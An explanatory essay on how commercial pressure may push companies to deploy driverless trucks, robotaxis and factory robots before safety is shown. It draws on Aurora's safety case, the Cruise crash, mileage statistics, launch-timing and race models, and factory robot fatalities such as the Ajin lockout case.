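# Commercial pressure to deploy driverless cars and robots before their safety is shown

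## What a safety case is and how a company decides to deploy

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses and moves in the physical world, such as a driverless car, a self-driving truck or a warehouse robot. Its mistakes can injure people who never chose to use it, so its maker has to judge whether it is safe enough before deploying it. The maker usually has to decide this while it is spending investors' money and earning little revenue, and while rivals work toward the same market. These pressures may lead a company to deploy before the evidence supports it, but whether they did has to be judged for each decision.

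Aurora Innovation, a Pittsburgh company that builds a self-driving system for heavy trucks, faced one such decision in the autumn of 2024. It had planned to run trucks with nobody on board between Dallas and Houston by the end of the year. In its *Third Quarter 2024 Shareholder Letter* (2024), dated October 30, the company moved the start to April 2025. Its trucks had already delivered more than 8,200 loads under human supervision, and customers had contracted all of the capacity planned for the launch. But Aurora had not finished validating how the system handled parts of surface-street driving and some rarer kinds of roadworks, or a few claims about the truck's redundant systems.

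Aurora could afford a limited delay. It had raised $483 million in August and held about $1.4 billion in cash and investments. It expected to use $175 million to $185 million a quarter, so each quarter of delay would use about an eighth of its reserves. Aurora called the financial effect of the new date negligible, which is plausible because it planned to launch with one driverless truck and expand to ten at most. Lee (2024), in *Self-driving truck company delays rollout*, quoted the company as saying that safety came first and that getting the launch right mattered more than meeting a date.

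### Claims, arguments and evidence

Aurora still lacked a finished safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *A Methodology for Automating Assurance Case Generation* (2020) divides a safety case into three elements. A claim is a statement of a property that needs assurance, for instance that the truck stops for a lane closure. Evidence is the support for the claim, such as test results or an analysis of the brakes. The argument is the reasoning that connects the two, including why the evidence is enough to support the claim.

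Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree. In the Goal Structuring Notation, which *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) describes, the top goal splits into narrower goals until each one ends in a piece of evidence, and a special symbol marks any undeveloped branch. For road vehicles, *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) explains that safety means the absence of unreasonable risk, so the argument has to deal with the risk that remains. The top goal is never zero risk because, as *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) explains, a public road is an open environment where some incidents are inevitable.

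The "stated setting" in the definition limits what a safety case covers. Engineers call it the operating domain, meaning the places, speeds, weather and tasks for which they designed the system. Aurora's safety case covered a single route. When its trucks first tried the road from El Paso to Phoenix, they drove most of it themselves, but the people on board had to step in at a border patrol station and at some complex roadworks. Much of the argument for one route may apply to the next, and Aurora expected to finish later safety cases faster, but somebody still has to check which parts apply.

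Aurora's "Autonomy Readiness Measure", a weighted measure of how complete its safety case was across all claims, stood at 97% at the end of October. This figure did not measure how safe the trucks were. The missing 3% included backup systems and the handling of unusual roadworks, both of which matter a great deal when something goes wrong in a truck with no driver.

A safety case is mature when independently checked evidence supports every claim for the planned use. Aurora had some outside evidence from J. J. Keller and Roadmaster, two organisations that train and evaluate commercial truck drivers. Aurora invited them to assess its system as they would a human driver, and says the system met or surpassed the standard for a licensed driver. These assessments are relevant to ordinary driving but provide little evidence about whether a backup takes over when the main system fails, because examiners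 of human drivers have no reason to test for that.

### A small safety case for a fenced robot arm

A simpler example is a factory robot arm that moves metal castings inside a fence. A worker occasionally goes in through a door to clear a jam. The hazard, or potential source of harm, is the moving arm. The risk combines how severe the harm would be with how probable it is. The operating domain is this one cell, with its castings, speeds and trained staff. The top claim might be that the arm never moves while a person is within its reach, and four narrower claims could support it.

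| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| People can get in only through the door | Inspection of the fence |
| Opening the door reliably triggers a stop | Analysis of the switch, the control logic and the motor drives |
| The arm is at rest before anyone can reach it | Measured stopping time and distance from the door |
| Nobody disables the door switch | A tamper-resistant switch and regular checks |

The second claim belongs to functional safety, the engineering discipline that keeps control system failures from causing harm. Under ISO 13849-1, a standard for machine controls, designers give each safety function a performance level from a to e, based on how often it fails dangerously, for example by letting the arm keep moving after the door opens. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019) gives the range of failure rates for each level from the standard's 2015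 edition. The right-hand column below converts these rates into the average time between dangerous failures for a machine that runs continuously.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between them |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 to 11 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
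| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

These intervals are much shorter across a fleet. A thousand arms at the weak end of level d, running continuously, would have a dangerous failure about every six weeks. Most of those failures would hurt nobody, because a failure can cause harm only if someone opens the door before the fault is noticed.

The level a function needs depends on whether the injury could be irreversible, whether people are exposed often or for long, and whether they could get out of the way. The arm could kill the worker and moves too fast to dodge, but the worker goes in rarely and briefly, so the function needs level d. If the worker went in every ten minutes, the function would need level e.

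The designer then adds up the dangerous failure rates of the components involved. In an invented example, if the door switch, the logic and six motor drives each have a dangerous failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, the total is 8 × 10⁻⁷, just inside level d. If the drives fail dangerously twice as often, the total is 1.4 × 10⁻⁶, and the function drops to level c. To qualify for a level, the function must also meet the standard's requirements for measures against software errors and other design faults.

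Even if all of that is in order, the third claim may still fail. The door is one metre from the nearest point the arm can reach, and a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers that distance in about 0.6 seconds. The maker measured a stopping time of 0.4 seconds, but on a new arm with a light load, and the customer wants to move heavy castings for ten years. A heavier load can lengthen the stop, and so can wear. If the loaded, worn arm needs 0.7 seconds, a person can reach it while it is still moving. Hauke and colleagues describe the effect of wear on a paper-cutting machine with a working life of around twenty years, and conclude that the machine has to detect when its stops grow too long and shut itself down.

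The case is immature because it makes a claim about heavy loads and old parts using evidence from light loads and new ones. The arm might well stop in time, and nobody has shown that it is dangerous. The maker could test the loaded arm, move the door further away or add a monitor for the stopping time, and then have an outsider check the result. These steps take time, money or floor space, and a maker with a delivery date may be tempted to skip them.

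### When nothing has broken

In the stopping-time example, the switch and the logic work as intended and the arm brakes as hard as it can, but the design is still inadequate for the situation. Adding up component failure rates cannot reveal this kind of problem, because no component has failed.

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact and began pulling over to reach a safe resting place, dragging her about 20 feet. Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, notes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) that the technical investigation Cruise commissioned identified no failure of hardware or software. He uses the term "functional insufficiencies" for such shortcomings,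 because the system ran as built but could not cope with a person under the car.

A fence helps with both kinds of problem because it keeps the number of possible situations small. An engineer can list every component in a door circuit, but nobody can list everything that might happen on a city street. This is even harder for robots run by vision-language-action models, which are single learned models that turn camera images and instructions into movement. Separate standards address this problem, including ISO 21448 for road vehicles and UL 4600 for the safety cases of autonomous products.

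### The steps of deployment

Companies usually deploy a vehicle in stages. They typically test it first in simulation or on a private track, then on public roads with a safety driver, a person in the vehicle who must take over when the automation fails. The company then removes the safety driver, starts charging for rides or freight, and expands to more vehicles, places and conditions. Between stages there may be a launch gate, a review with set criteria that the system must pass. Aurora's gate before driverless operation was closing its safety case.

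California has written part of this sequence into law. Under rules the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announced in April, a manufacturer must test first with a safety driver and then without one before it applies for commercial deployment (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Each testing phase requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy trucks. The manufacturer must also prepare a safety case covering hardware, software and operations. The DMV will review it and may consult outside experts, according to a summary by the law firm Sidley, *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

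The order of the steps can vary. Aurora hauled freight for customers long before it was ready to run trucks without people in the cab. Cruise needed permission from one California agency to operate without a safety driver and from another to charge fares.

We use "commercial pressure" to mean any influence of revenue, funding, rivals or production targets on when or how a company deploys a system. It can act at every step. Closed testing earns nothing, which gives a company a reason to cut it short. On public roads, a mileage requirement gives a company some incentive to drive easy miles, because they count as much as hard ones. Safety drivers are expensive, and so are the remote staff who replace them. Aurora expected each remote specialist to support at least ten trucks by the end of 2025, and told shareholders that this ratio mattered for reaching a positive gross profit. The ratio also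 determines how much human attention a truck in trouble can get. Once a company starts paid service, it has contracts to meet and customers who expect delivery.

Expanding a service may get less scrutiny than launching it, even though expansion changes the operating domain and so reopens the safety case. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in 15 US metropolitan areas, had added freeways to its service in several of them. On November 11, 2026, the DMV barred it from California freeways after its cars repeatedly drove into construction zones. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo then paused freeway rides in all its markets, including those outside California. It was the company's second halt to freeway rides in California that year. A regulator or a company can reverse one step of an expansion and leave the others in place. California's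 new rules provide for this by letting the DMV limit a fleet's size, location, speed or the weather it drives in.

### How to tell whether money mattered

Commercial pressure in this sense is almost always present, so its presence does not show that it changed a decision. Evidence that it did comes in three grades.

The strongest evidence comes from a company's own documents and admissions, such as internal emails, launch criteria and board papers, or from an official investigation that rests on them. These still need careful reading, because companies write for an audience. Aurora's letter is good evidence that gaps remained in its safety case, since the company had no obvious reason to invent them, but weaker evidence that money played no part in choosing the new date. Koopman recommends assuming that the reports Cruise commissioned after the crash present the company as favourably as possible,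 which makes the failings they concede more credible.

Testimony and allegations from employees, former employees and people suing the company come next. An insider may have been in the meeting where managers dropped a test to keep a launch date, and may be the only source for that decision. But the same person may have seen only part of the process or be in a dispute with the employer. Such accounts are more credible when several people give them independently or when a document supports them.

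The weakest grade of evidence is inference from timing or circumstance, as when a company launches shortly before a funding round and an observer concludes that the funding round caused the launch. Koopman makes a careful inference of this kind in his paper. He writes that Cruise's removal of safety drivers "seems motivated by business and publicity interests", and points to earlier incidents in which its cars had obstructed emergency crews. Those incidents are good evidence that the removal was premature, but they don't show why Cruise did it, so Koopman was right to qualify his claim with "seems".

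Timing is weak evidence partly because coincidences are easy to find. A public company reports results every three months, so any launch date falls within about seven weeks of the end of a quarter. Private companies raise money often enough that much the same is true of them. Real technical progress also makes a system more ready to launch and investors more willing to fund it, so launches and funding would tend to occur together even if neither influenced the other.

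The same facts can also support opposite explanations. Aurora raised its $483 million in August and postponed its launch in October. One could say that the new money relieved the pressure to launch and let the company afford an honest delay. If Aurora had launched in December instead, one could have said that it owed its new shareholders a result. To choose between these explanations, we would need evidence from inside the company, such as a written record of why managers relaxed a launch criterion as the date approached or cancelled a test.

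## How long proof takes and what waiting costs

The most direct evidence that a driverless car is safe would be a long record of driving without serious harm. Basic statistics determines how long that record must be. Showing that the car has a low death rate would take far more driving than a company can do before launch, so every launch has to rely partly on other evidence. The company also keeps spending money while it waits.

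### The zero-failure test

Suppose a car causes deaths at a constant rate of r per mile, and each death is independent of the others. The chance that it drives n miles without a death is then e^(−rn). To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below r, a tester needs enough miles without a death that a car with a rate of r or worse would have at most a 5% chance of the same record. Setting e^(−rn) = 0.05 gives n = −ln(0.05)/r, or about 3/r miles.

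*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) gives a general formula for how many miles a car must drive without a death to show that its rate of deaths per mile is below r. The formula is −ln(α)/r, where α is the accepted chance of passing a car whose rate is r or worse. The required distance is about 3/r miles at 95% confidence and 9.2/r miles at 99.99%. Driving only 1/r miles without a death would prove little, because a car that kills someone every 100 million miles on average still has a 37% chance of driving that far without a death.

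*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied this test to American roads. In 2013, 1.09 people died there per 100 million miles driven, so driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that they were at least as safe. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

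Even a car that is safer than the average human driver may fail this test. A car as safe as the average driver has a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. A car twice as safe has a 22% chance, and one ten times as safe has a 74% chance. After a single death, the tester would need about 435 million miles in total to support the same conclusion.

Showing that the car is better than human drivers takes even longer. The last column below gives the distance needed for an 80% chance of showing this if the car really is 20% better. The times are for the same fleet of 100 cars.

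| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without a failure | Miles to show a 20% improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million (12.5 years) | 11 billion (500 years) |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million (2 months) | 161 million (7.3 years) |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million (1 month) | 65 million (3 years) |

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND's model uses a Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The 275-million-mile figure doesn't depend on that approximation. The 11-billion-mile figure does, but a test that long would involve about a hundred deaths, enough for the approximation to work well. The objection is stronger for cars that are far safer than humans, since they would have few deaths to count.

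The benchmark also changes over time. The US death rate was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994. By the first half of 2026 it had fallen to 1.02, according to *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities in First Half of 2026*, a release from NHTSA, the federal road safety agency. At that rate the test takes 294 million miles. A stricter benchmark would exclude drunk and otherwise impaired drivers. Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self driving cars* cites Koopman's rough estimate that unimpaired drivers go 200 million miles between deaths, which would raise the requirement to 600 million.

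The record may not apply to the car the company launches. *Certified Control* (2021) points out that changing the code invalidates the statistical evidence from earlier miles. In practice, most of that evidence may still be relevant after a small change, but someone has to show that it is. The rule also works for hours, so showing that a robot has fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours would take 3 million hours without one.

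### Shorter tests and their assumptions

Less serious crashes are much more common than fatal ones, so counting them gives an answer sooner. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, Bishop (2016) suggested testing 100 cars for a year at 10,000 miles each. He argued that seat belts and airbags will still keep most crashes from becoming fatal when a computer is driving.

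Crash counts can be used to estimate deaths from driverless cars if those cars' crashes are about as deadly as those of human drivers, who cause one death for every 174 reported crashes. But belts and airbags don't protect pedestrians, and a car's software can add to the harm after the impact, as it did when the Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian. A crash count would record that whole event as one crash.

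Near misses, such as hard braking to avoid a cyclist, happen even more often. They help predict crashes if both have the same causes and occur in a stable ratio. However, a car that fails to detect cyclists doesn't brake for them, so its logs may contain nothing unusual until it hits someone.

Simulation can supply almost unlimited miles. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) describes the idea of driving tens of billions of miles in a virtual world to reach targets that no road fleet could. For those miles to count like real ones, the simulated road users have to behave like real people, and rare dangers have to occur about as often as they do on the road. However many miles the simulation runs, it won't show how the software responds to a person under the car if nobody thought to include that situation.

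A tester can also combine road miles with earlier evidence about the design. In an example from *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), this cuts the requirement from 275 million miles to 69 million. The reduction is justified only if the earlier evidence is reliable. Engineers who start out too confident in their design will accept too few miles, and pressure to deploy quickly gives a company a reason to be overconfident.

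### What a month of delay costs

Aurora had nearly $1.2 billion left at the end of June 2026, after using $225 million of operating cash in the previous three months, according to CFi.CN's *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. At that rate the money would last about 16 months. Revenue for the quarter was $2 million.

Aurora planned to have 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026, with revenue running at about $80 million a year. That is less than $7 million a month, against spending of $75 million a month. Even if a delay cost Aurora all of this revenue, the loss would be small next to its ordinary spending.

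A late launch could do more damage by making it harder to raise money. Investors can count trucks and compare revenue with a forecast more easily than they can judge a safety case. In October 2026, FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026) reported that Aurora expected revenue in 2027 to be 150% above its level in late 2026. A company that misses such a forecast may have to accept worse terms in its next funding round. If its money is nearly gone, a one-month delay could put it out of business.

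A company that arrives late may also lose its market. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) lists the advantages of coming first, including data, talent, reputation and customers who find it costly to switch. The strength of these advantages in driverless transport is uncertain. A passenger can switch taxi apps in a minute, but a freight company that has rebuilt its depots around one supplier's trucks would find switching harder.

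### A model of when to launch

We can use a simple model to see when a company's interest differs from the public's. Launching a month earlier gives the company a benefit B, through revenue, easier fundraising and a better place in the market. It also adds expected harm H, the cost of each possible accident multiplied by its probability. The company bears only a share s of this harm, through damages, insurance and lost business, while victims and others bear the rest.

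The company gains from the earlier launch if B is greater than sH. If B is also the whole benefit to the public, the public gains only if B is greater than H. An earlier launch therefore benefits the company but harms the public when B is between sH and H.

Suppose B is $10 million and H is $40 million today but halves every six months as engineers fix faults. The public does best if the company launches after 12 months, when H has fallen to $10 million. A company that bears half the harm would launch after six months, when its share of H has fallen to $10 million.

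| Share of harm the company bears | Company launches | Months too early | Net cost to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | After 12 months | 0 | None |
| Half | After 6 months | 6 | $27 million |
| A quarter | At once | 12 | $140 million |

In this example, each halving of the company's share brings the launch forward by six months. If engineers could halve the harm every two months, halving the share would bring the launch forward by only two months. The conflict therefore matters most when a system is improving slowly.

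Treating B as the whole public benefit is a strong assumption. If half of B is business the company takes from a rival, the public gains only $5 million a month, and the best date is later, at month 18. If passengers and other road users gain $10 million a month on top of the original B, the best date is earlier, at month 6. If they gain more than that, a company that bears half the harm would launch too late. As Gans (2024) notes, economists have usually worried that new technology spreads too slowly.

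Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) reach a related result in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, using a fuller model in which society learns about the risks over time. Adoption is inefficient when companies ignore part of the damage they cause, and it should ideally be slow at first and then speed up.

As a company runs low on cash, launching on time becomes more valuable to it, so B rises. Meanwhile s may fall, because a company with $50 million left cannot pay $500 million in damages. Insurance can restore some of the incentive for safety if the insurer charges more for a riskier launch.

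### When rivals race

A rival raises B by threatening to take the market first. If B doubles to $20 million for this reason, the company that bears half the harm launches immediately instead of after six months. The best launch date for the public stays the same, because the extra $10 million is a transfer from one company to another.

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled how far such a race can erode safety. They had in mind teams racing to build the first powerful AI, but meant the model to apply to other technology races too. Each of n teams has a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its project then succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise ends in disaster. The number e measures how much a team minds losing, from 0, where it doesn't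 care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning in proportion to 1/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth e times the safety level. But the cut also makes disaster slightly more likely in the 1/n of cases where the team, one of n, would have won anyway. The two effects balance when safety equals μ/(en), so each team chooses that level, up to a maximum of 1. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time. With five teams, it ends in disaster 80% of the time. If the teams mind losing only half as much (e = 0.5), the risk falls to zero for two teams and 60% for five.

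Better information can make the race more dangerous. With two teams and e = 1, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if the teams learn their own capabilities or each other's. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that sees a close rival has a reason to cut precautions. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), which tested human players, similarly found that participants who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. The players were not managers with a real company at stake, but the result is a reason to look closely at companies that trail a leader.

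Armstrong and colleagues' model fits driverless cars only loosely, so its percentages are not forecasts for this industry. Because several companies can share the market, losing the race is rarely as bad as a disaster. Most accidents also harm a few people without ending anyone's project.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two companies that share the risk of a disaster that would end both their businesses. For driverless cars, the equivalent would be a ban after a terrible crash. When the risk is low compared with the profit from advancing, each company keeps going regardless of what the other does. When the risk is high, each prefers to stop only if the other stops too. Both stop by a definite point if they see each other's decisions immediately, but they may never stop if each learns too slowly that the other has stopped.

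In their model, the danger comes from developing the technology further, whereas a driverless fleet creates danger for as long as it drives. The point about seeing a rival's decisions still applies to driverless cars. A company can easily see when its rival starts driverless service but not whether the rival finished its tests first, so it may feel pressure from a launch without knowing how cautious the rival was.

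### The case for launching early

Waiting can also lead to more deaths, if the cars would have prevented them. Airbags are a precedent, because manufacturers improved the designs after putting them on the road. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that frontal airbags saved 50,457 lives in the United States between 1975 and 2017, while airbag deployments killed 320 people up to 2009. Scanlon and colleagues work for Waymo, which has an interest in the comparison, but the airbag estimates come from others.

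Kalra and Groves make the strongest case for early deployment in *The Enemy of Good*, a RAND study from 2017. They compared allowing driverless cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. They ran their model on 500 possible futures, varying how fast the cars improve, how fast people adopt them and how the safety of ordinary cars changes. The 10% policy saved more lives than waiting in every future over the long term, and in most of them over the short term.

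RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) sets out two of these futures. In one, cars that are 10% safer than humans go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035, and account for 80% of miles after 40 years. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. Adoption then takes 30 years, and the cars save 580,000 lives by 2070, about half a million fewer than in the first.

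Kalra, one of the two researchers, was married to the co-founder and president of Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company. RAND disclosed this and said that neither her husband nor his employers had influenced the report.

The estimate of half a million lives is for a 20-year delay across the whole industry, so it is little help in judging one company's launch date. A new fleet that drives 50 million miles a year would replace human driving that causes about one death every two years. If its cars are 10% safer than human drivers, launching a year earlier directly saves about one twentieth of a life. An earlier launch can save more only if it leads driverless cars to improve sooner or to be adopted sooner on a much larger scale.

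The argument also depends on the cars already being safer than human drivers, and a 10% advantage is extremely hard to verify. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, verifying it using deaths would take about 51 billion miles of driving, or more than 2,300 years for the 100-car fleet in their example. Using reported crashes would take about 290 million miles. A regulator could therefore adopt the 10% rule without being able to tell which companies met it. RAND acknowledges that there is no accepted method for deciding when a car has crossed the threshold.

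Large safety advantages show up much sooner. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles. IIHS couldn't make the same comparison for Waymo's competitors because they don't publish their mileage. Even The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* says that most other robotaxi companies have driven too little for anyone to know how safe their cars are. Waymo's record is a good reason to let it operate where it has shown these results, but it doesn't justify an early launch by a rival.

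Reducing total deaths may not be enough to make a system acceptable, either. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines that driverless cars cut US road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but that every victim is a child on a school crossing, hit by a car that ran a red light. Most people would object to such cars despite the 30,000 lives saved. The example is extreme, but it shows why we can't tell from an average whether a company has dealt with a particular known hazard.

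If the cars are not yet safer than people, the case for launching depends on whether deployment is what makes them safer. RAND argues that the software learns from experience, and that more cars on more roads gain experience faster. But the cars also improve without paying customers, through test drives with safety drivers, simulation and better sensors. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) calls the first kind of improvement learning by doing and the second learning by waiting. If most of the progress comes from waiting, an early launch adds risk and the company learns little from it.

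In RAND's two scenarios, much of the gain from early sales comes from starting adoption 20 years earlier, because people replace their cars slowly. Learning matters less than one might expect, since the cars become nearly perfect in 2035 with early sales and by 2040 without them. But driverless cars have mostly arrived in company fleets, and a company with enough money can expand a fleet within a few years. An early start may therefore matter less than it does in RAND's scenarios.

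A company can learn from deployment without putting many people at risk if it keeps the fleet small until the results are in. A car with a death rate of r per mile will cause three deaths on average in 3/r miles. A car twice as dangerous will cause about six over the same distance, though a company that watches its record would probably stop sooner. The harm grows when the company adds thousands of cars before it has learned from the first hundred. Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend limiting how fast a company can scale up, which would allow both kinds of learning. Kalra and Paddock proposed pilot studies before widespread use, with rules that change as evidence arrives.

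### Why a company may choose to wait

A serious crash can destroy the company that caused it, so managers have a selfish reason to be cautious. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi service the year after the dragging crash. A company can lose far more than the damages a court would award, so in the launch model its share of the harm can rise above 1. The company would then wait longer to launch than the public interest requires.

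The strength of this incentive depends on what the company has to lose. Suppose a fleet drives a million miles a month and kills people at three times the human rate. The chance of a death in any month is about 3%. If a death would wipe out $2 billion of the company's value, the expected loss is about $65 million a month, so an earlier launch worth $10 million a month is a bad bet. If the whole company is worth only $200 million, the expected loss is about $6.5 million a month, so the same launch looks worthwhile.

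Kalra concluded that the right time to launch probably lies somewhere between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect". She also warned that a backlash against one crash could halt the industry. A careful company can therefore suffer for a careless rival's crash, and the rival has no reason to take that loss into account.

Serious crashes are also rare enough that a company may expect to reach its next funding round before one happens. The fleet in this example is three times as deadly as human drivers, but it still has a 67% chance of going a year without killing anyone. If the company has one year of money left and investors want to see driverless cars on the road, its managers may prefer those odds to the near certainty of running out of cash.

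## Factory robots: fences, standards and production pressure

Factories have used robots since 1961, so factory robots have a much longer safety record than driverless cars. Commercial pressure in a factory recurs every time the line stops and someone has to decide how carefully to restart it, whereas for a robotaxi company it is strongest when choosing a launch date.

### How fences came before standards

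In 1961 General Motors put a Unimate, the first industrial robot, to work lifting hot castings out of a die-casting machine at a plant near Trenton, New Jersey. The arm weighed nearly two tonnes, repeated a stored sequence of movements and could not detect people. Early buyers mostly gave such robots hot, heavy or dirty jobs, so they had little reason to keep people nearby. Keeping workers away was therefore inexpensive, and it protected them without requiring the robot to sense anything.

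A fence stops working when somebody has a reason to go inside it. A one-ton robot fetched parts from storage racks at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan. On January 25, 1979, it began running slowly, and Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker, reportedly climbed into the rack to get the parts by hand, according to Guinness World Records' *First human killed by a robot*. The robot's arm struck his head and killed him. His family argued that the robot had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise. A jury ordered its manufacturer, a division of Litton Industries, to pay them $10 million, according to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*.

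The manufacturer paid, although Williams apparently went in to keep parts moving for Ford. Workers' compensation laws in the United States generally prevent a worker's family from suing the employer for negligence, so the obvious target is the machine's maker. The company that sets the pace of work may therefore pay for only a small share of the harm.

Kenji Urada, a 37-year-old maintenance worker, died in July 1981 at a Kawasaki Heavy Industries plant in Akashi, Japan. He had gone to check a robot that stood behind a fence, and opening the gate would have cut its power. Japanese officials concluded that he climbed over the fence instead and accidentally switched the robot on. Its arm pinned him against a gear-cutting machine. Ford's robot allegedly lacked basic protection, while Kawasaki's had a fence and a gate switch, but these safeguards depended on people using the gate.

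Japan's labour ministry added rules for robots to its safety regulations in 1983, including a requirement for fences or equivalent protection. The first US standard, R15.06, followed in 1986, written by the Robotic Industries Association, a trade group that later became part of the Association for Advancing Automation (A3). The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the first edition of ISO 10218 in 1992. The US and international standards came 25 and 31 years after the first installation, and the US one came seven years after Williams's death.

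Commercial pressure probably explains little of this gap. American factories had only a few thousand robots around 1980, and general rules on guarding machinery already applied to them. But the R15.06 standard was voluntary, and the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has policed robots mainly through its general rules.

### Clearing a fault without locking out the power

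The most important of these general rules is lockout, which OSHA has required since 1989 for most servicing and maintenance. Before entering a robot cell, a worker switches off the power, locks the switch with a personal padlock, releases any stored energy such as air pressure, and checks that the machine will not start. A door switch alone may not be enough, because a colleague could close the door and press restart without seeing the person inside.

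Lockout takes time, and most of the faults that require it are trivial. Suppose a line runs 16 hours a day for 300 days a year and has one sensor fault an hour. If locking out adds four minutes to each repair, the plant loses 320 hours of production a year. If an hour of production earns $2,000, the procedure costs $640,000 a year. These figures are invented, but they show why a supervisor with a target to meet might let workers skip lockout, since doing so almost always saves time without injuring anyone.

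At Ajin USA in Cusseta, Alabama, supervisors did ignore unsafe practices. The Korean-owned company stamped metal parts for Hyundai and Kia and employed about 700 people. Regina Elsea, a 20-year-old temporary worker, had operated machines there for about three months, according to Business Insurance's *Auto parts maker must pay more than $1M in worker's death* (2023). On June 18, 2016, her line stopped, and she and three co-workers went into a robot cell to clear a sensor fault. None had locked out the power. A robot restarted and crushed her, and she died the next day.

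Ajin had written lockout procedures. But according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Auto-Parts Manufacturing Company Sentenced in Worker Death Case*, workers entered cells without following them at least five times in the 15 minutes before the accident, in front of supervisors who did nothing. On two other occasions, the supervisors themselves entered without following the procedures. Ajin knew that its supervisors had not effectively enforced the procedures for at least two years. OSHA also cited the company for failing to provide safety locks.

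The evidence on production targets comes mainly from OSHA officials. In the U.S. Department of Labor's *Alabama auto parts supplier to Kia and Hyundai, staffing agencies face $2.5M* (2016), David Michaels, then head of OSHA, blamed the quotas that Hyundai and Kia set for their suppliers. He said workers often had to work six and sometimes seven days a week to meet them, and that Ajin appeared to have cut corners on safety to reduce its costs. Michaels had travelled to Korea in 2015 to warn managers at both carmakers about conditions at their suppliers. In OSHA's *Administrative law judge affirms citations* (2023), the agency's regional administrator said Ajin "took shortcuts to minimize downtime and maintain production".

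Ajin's guilty plea is strong evidence that it knew about and tolerated entries made without lockout. The officials' account of its motive is less certain, since OSHA was a party to the case and neither statement cites an internal document linking a particular quota to the shortcuts. Their account is still much stronger than an inference from timing alone, because skipping lockout has hardly any benefit except saving time.

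In December 2016, OSHA proposed a combined $2.57 million in penalties against Ajin and two staffing agencies. A federal court sentenced Ajin nearly four years later, on November 9, 2020 (OSHA, *Auto Parts Manufacturer Agrees to Implement Aggressive Safety and Health Policies*, 2020). Ajin had to pay a $500,000 fine, the legal maximum, and $1 million to Elsea's estate. The court also put the company on probation for three years, with an outside auditor overseeing a safety plan that included weekly lockout inspections.

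In the separate civil case, an administrative law judge upheld most of the citations in February 2023. OSHA put the penalties at more than $1.3 million, while Business Insurance reported $1,072,498. The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, the independent body that hears such disputes, then agreed to review the decision. Its *Briefing Notice* lists questions that include whether the judge was right to call some violations willful, based partly on the criminal plea, and whether he properly rejected Ajin's claim that OSHA was biased against Korean employers.

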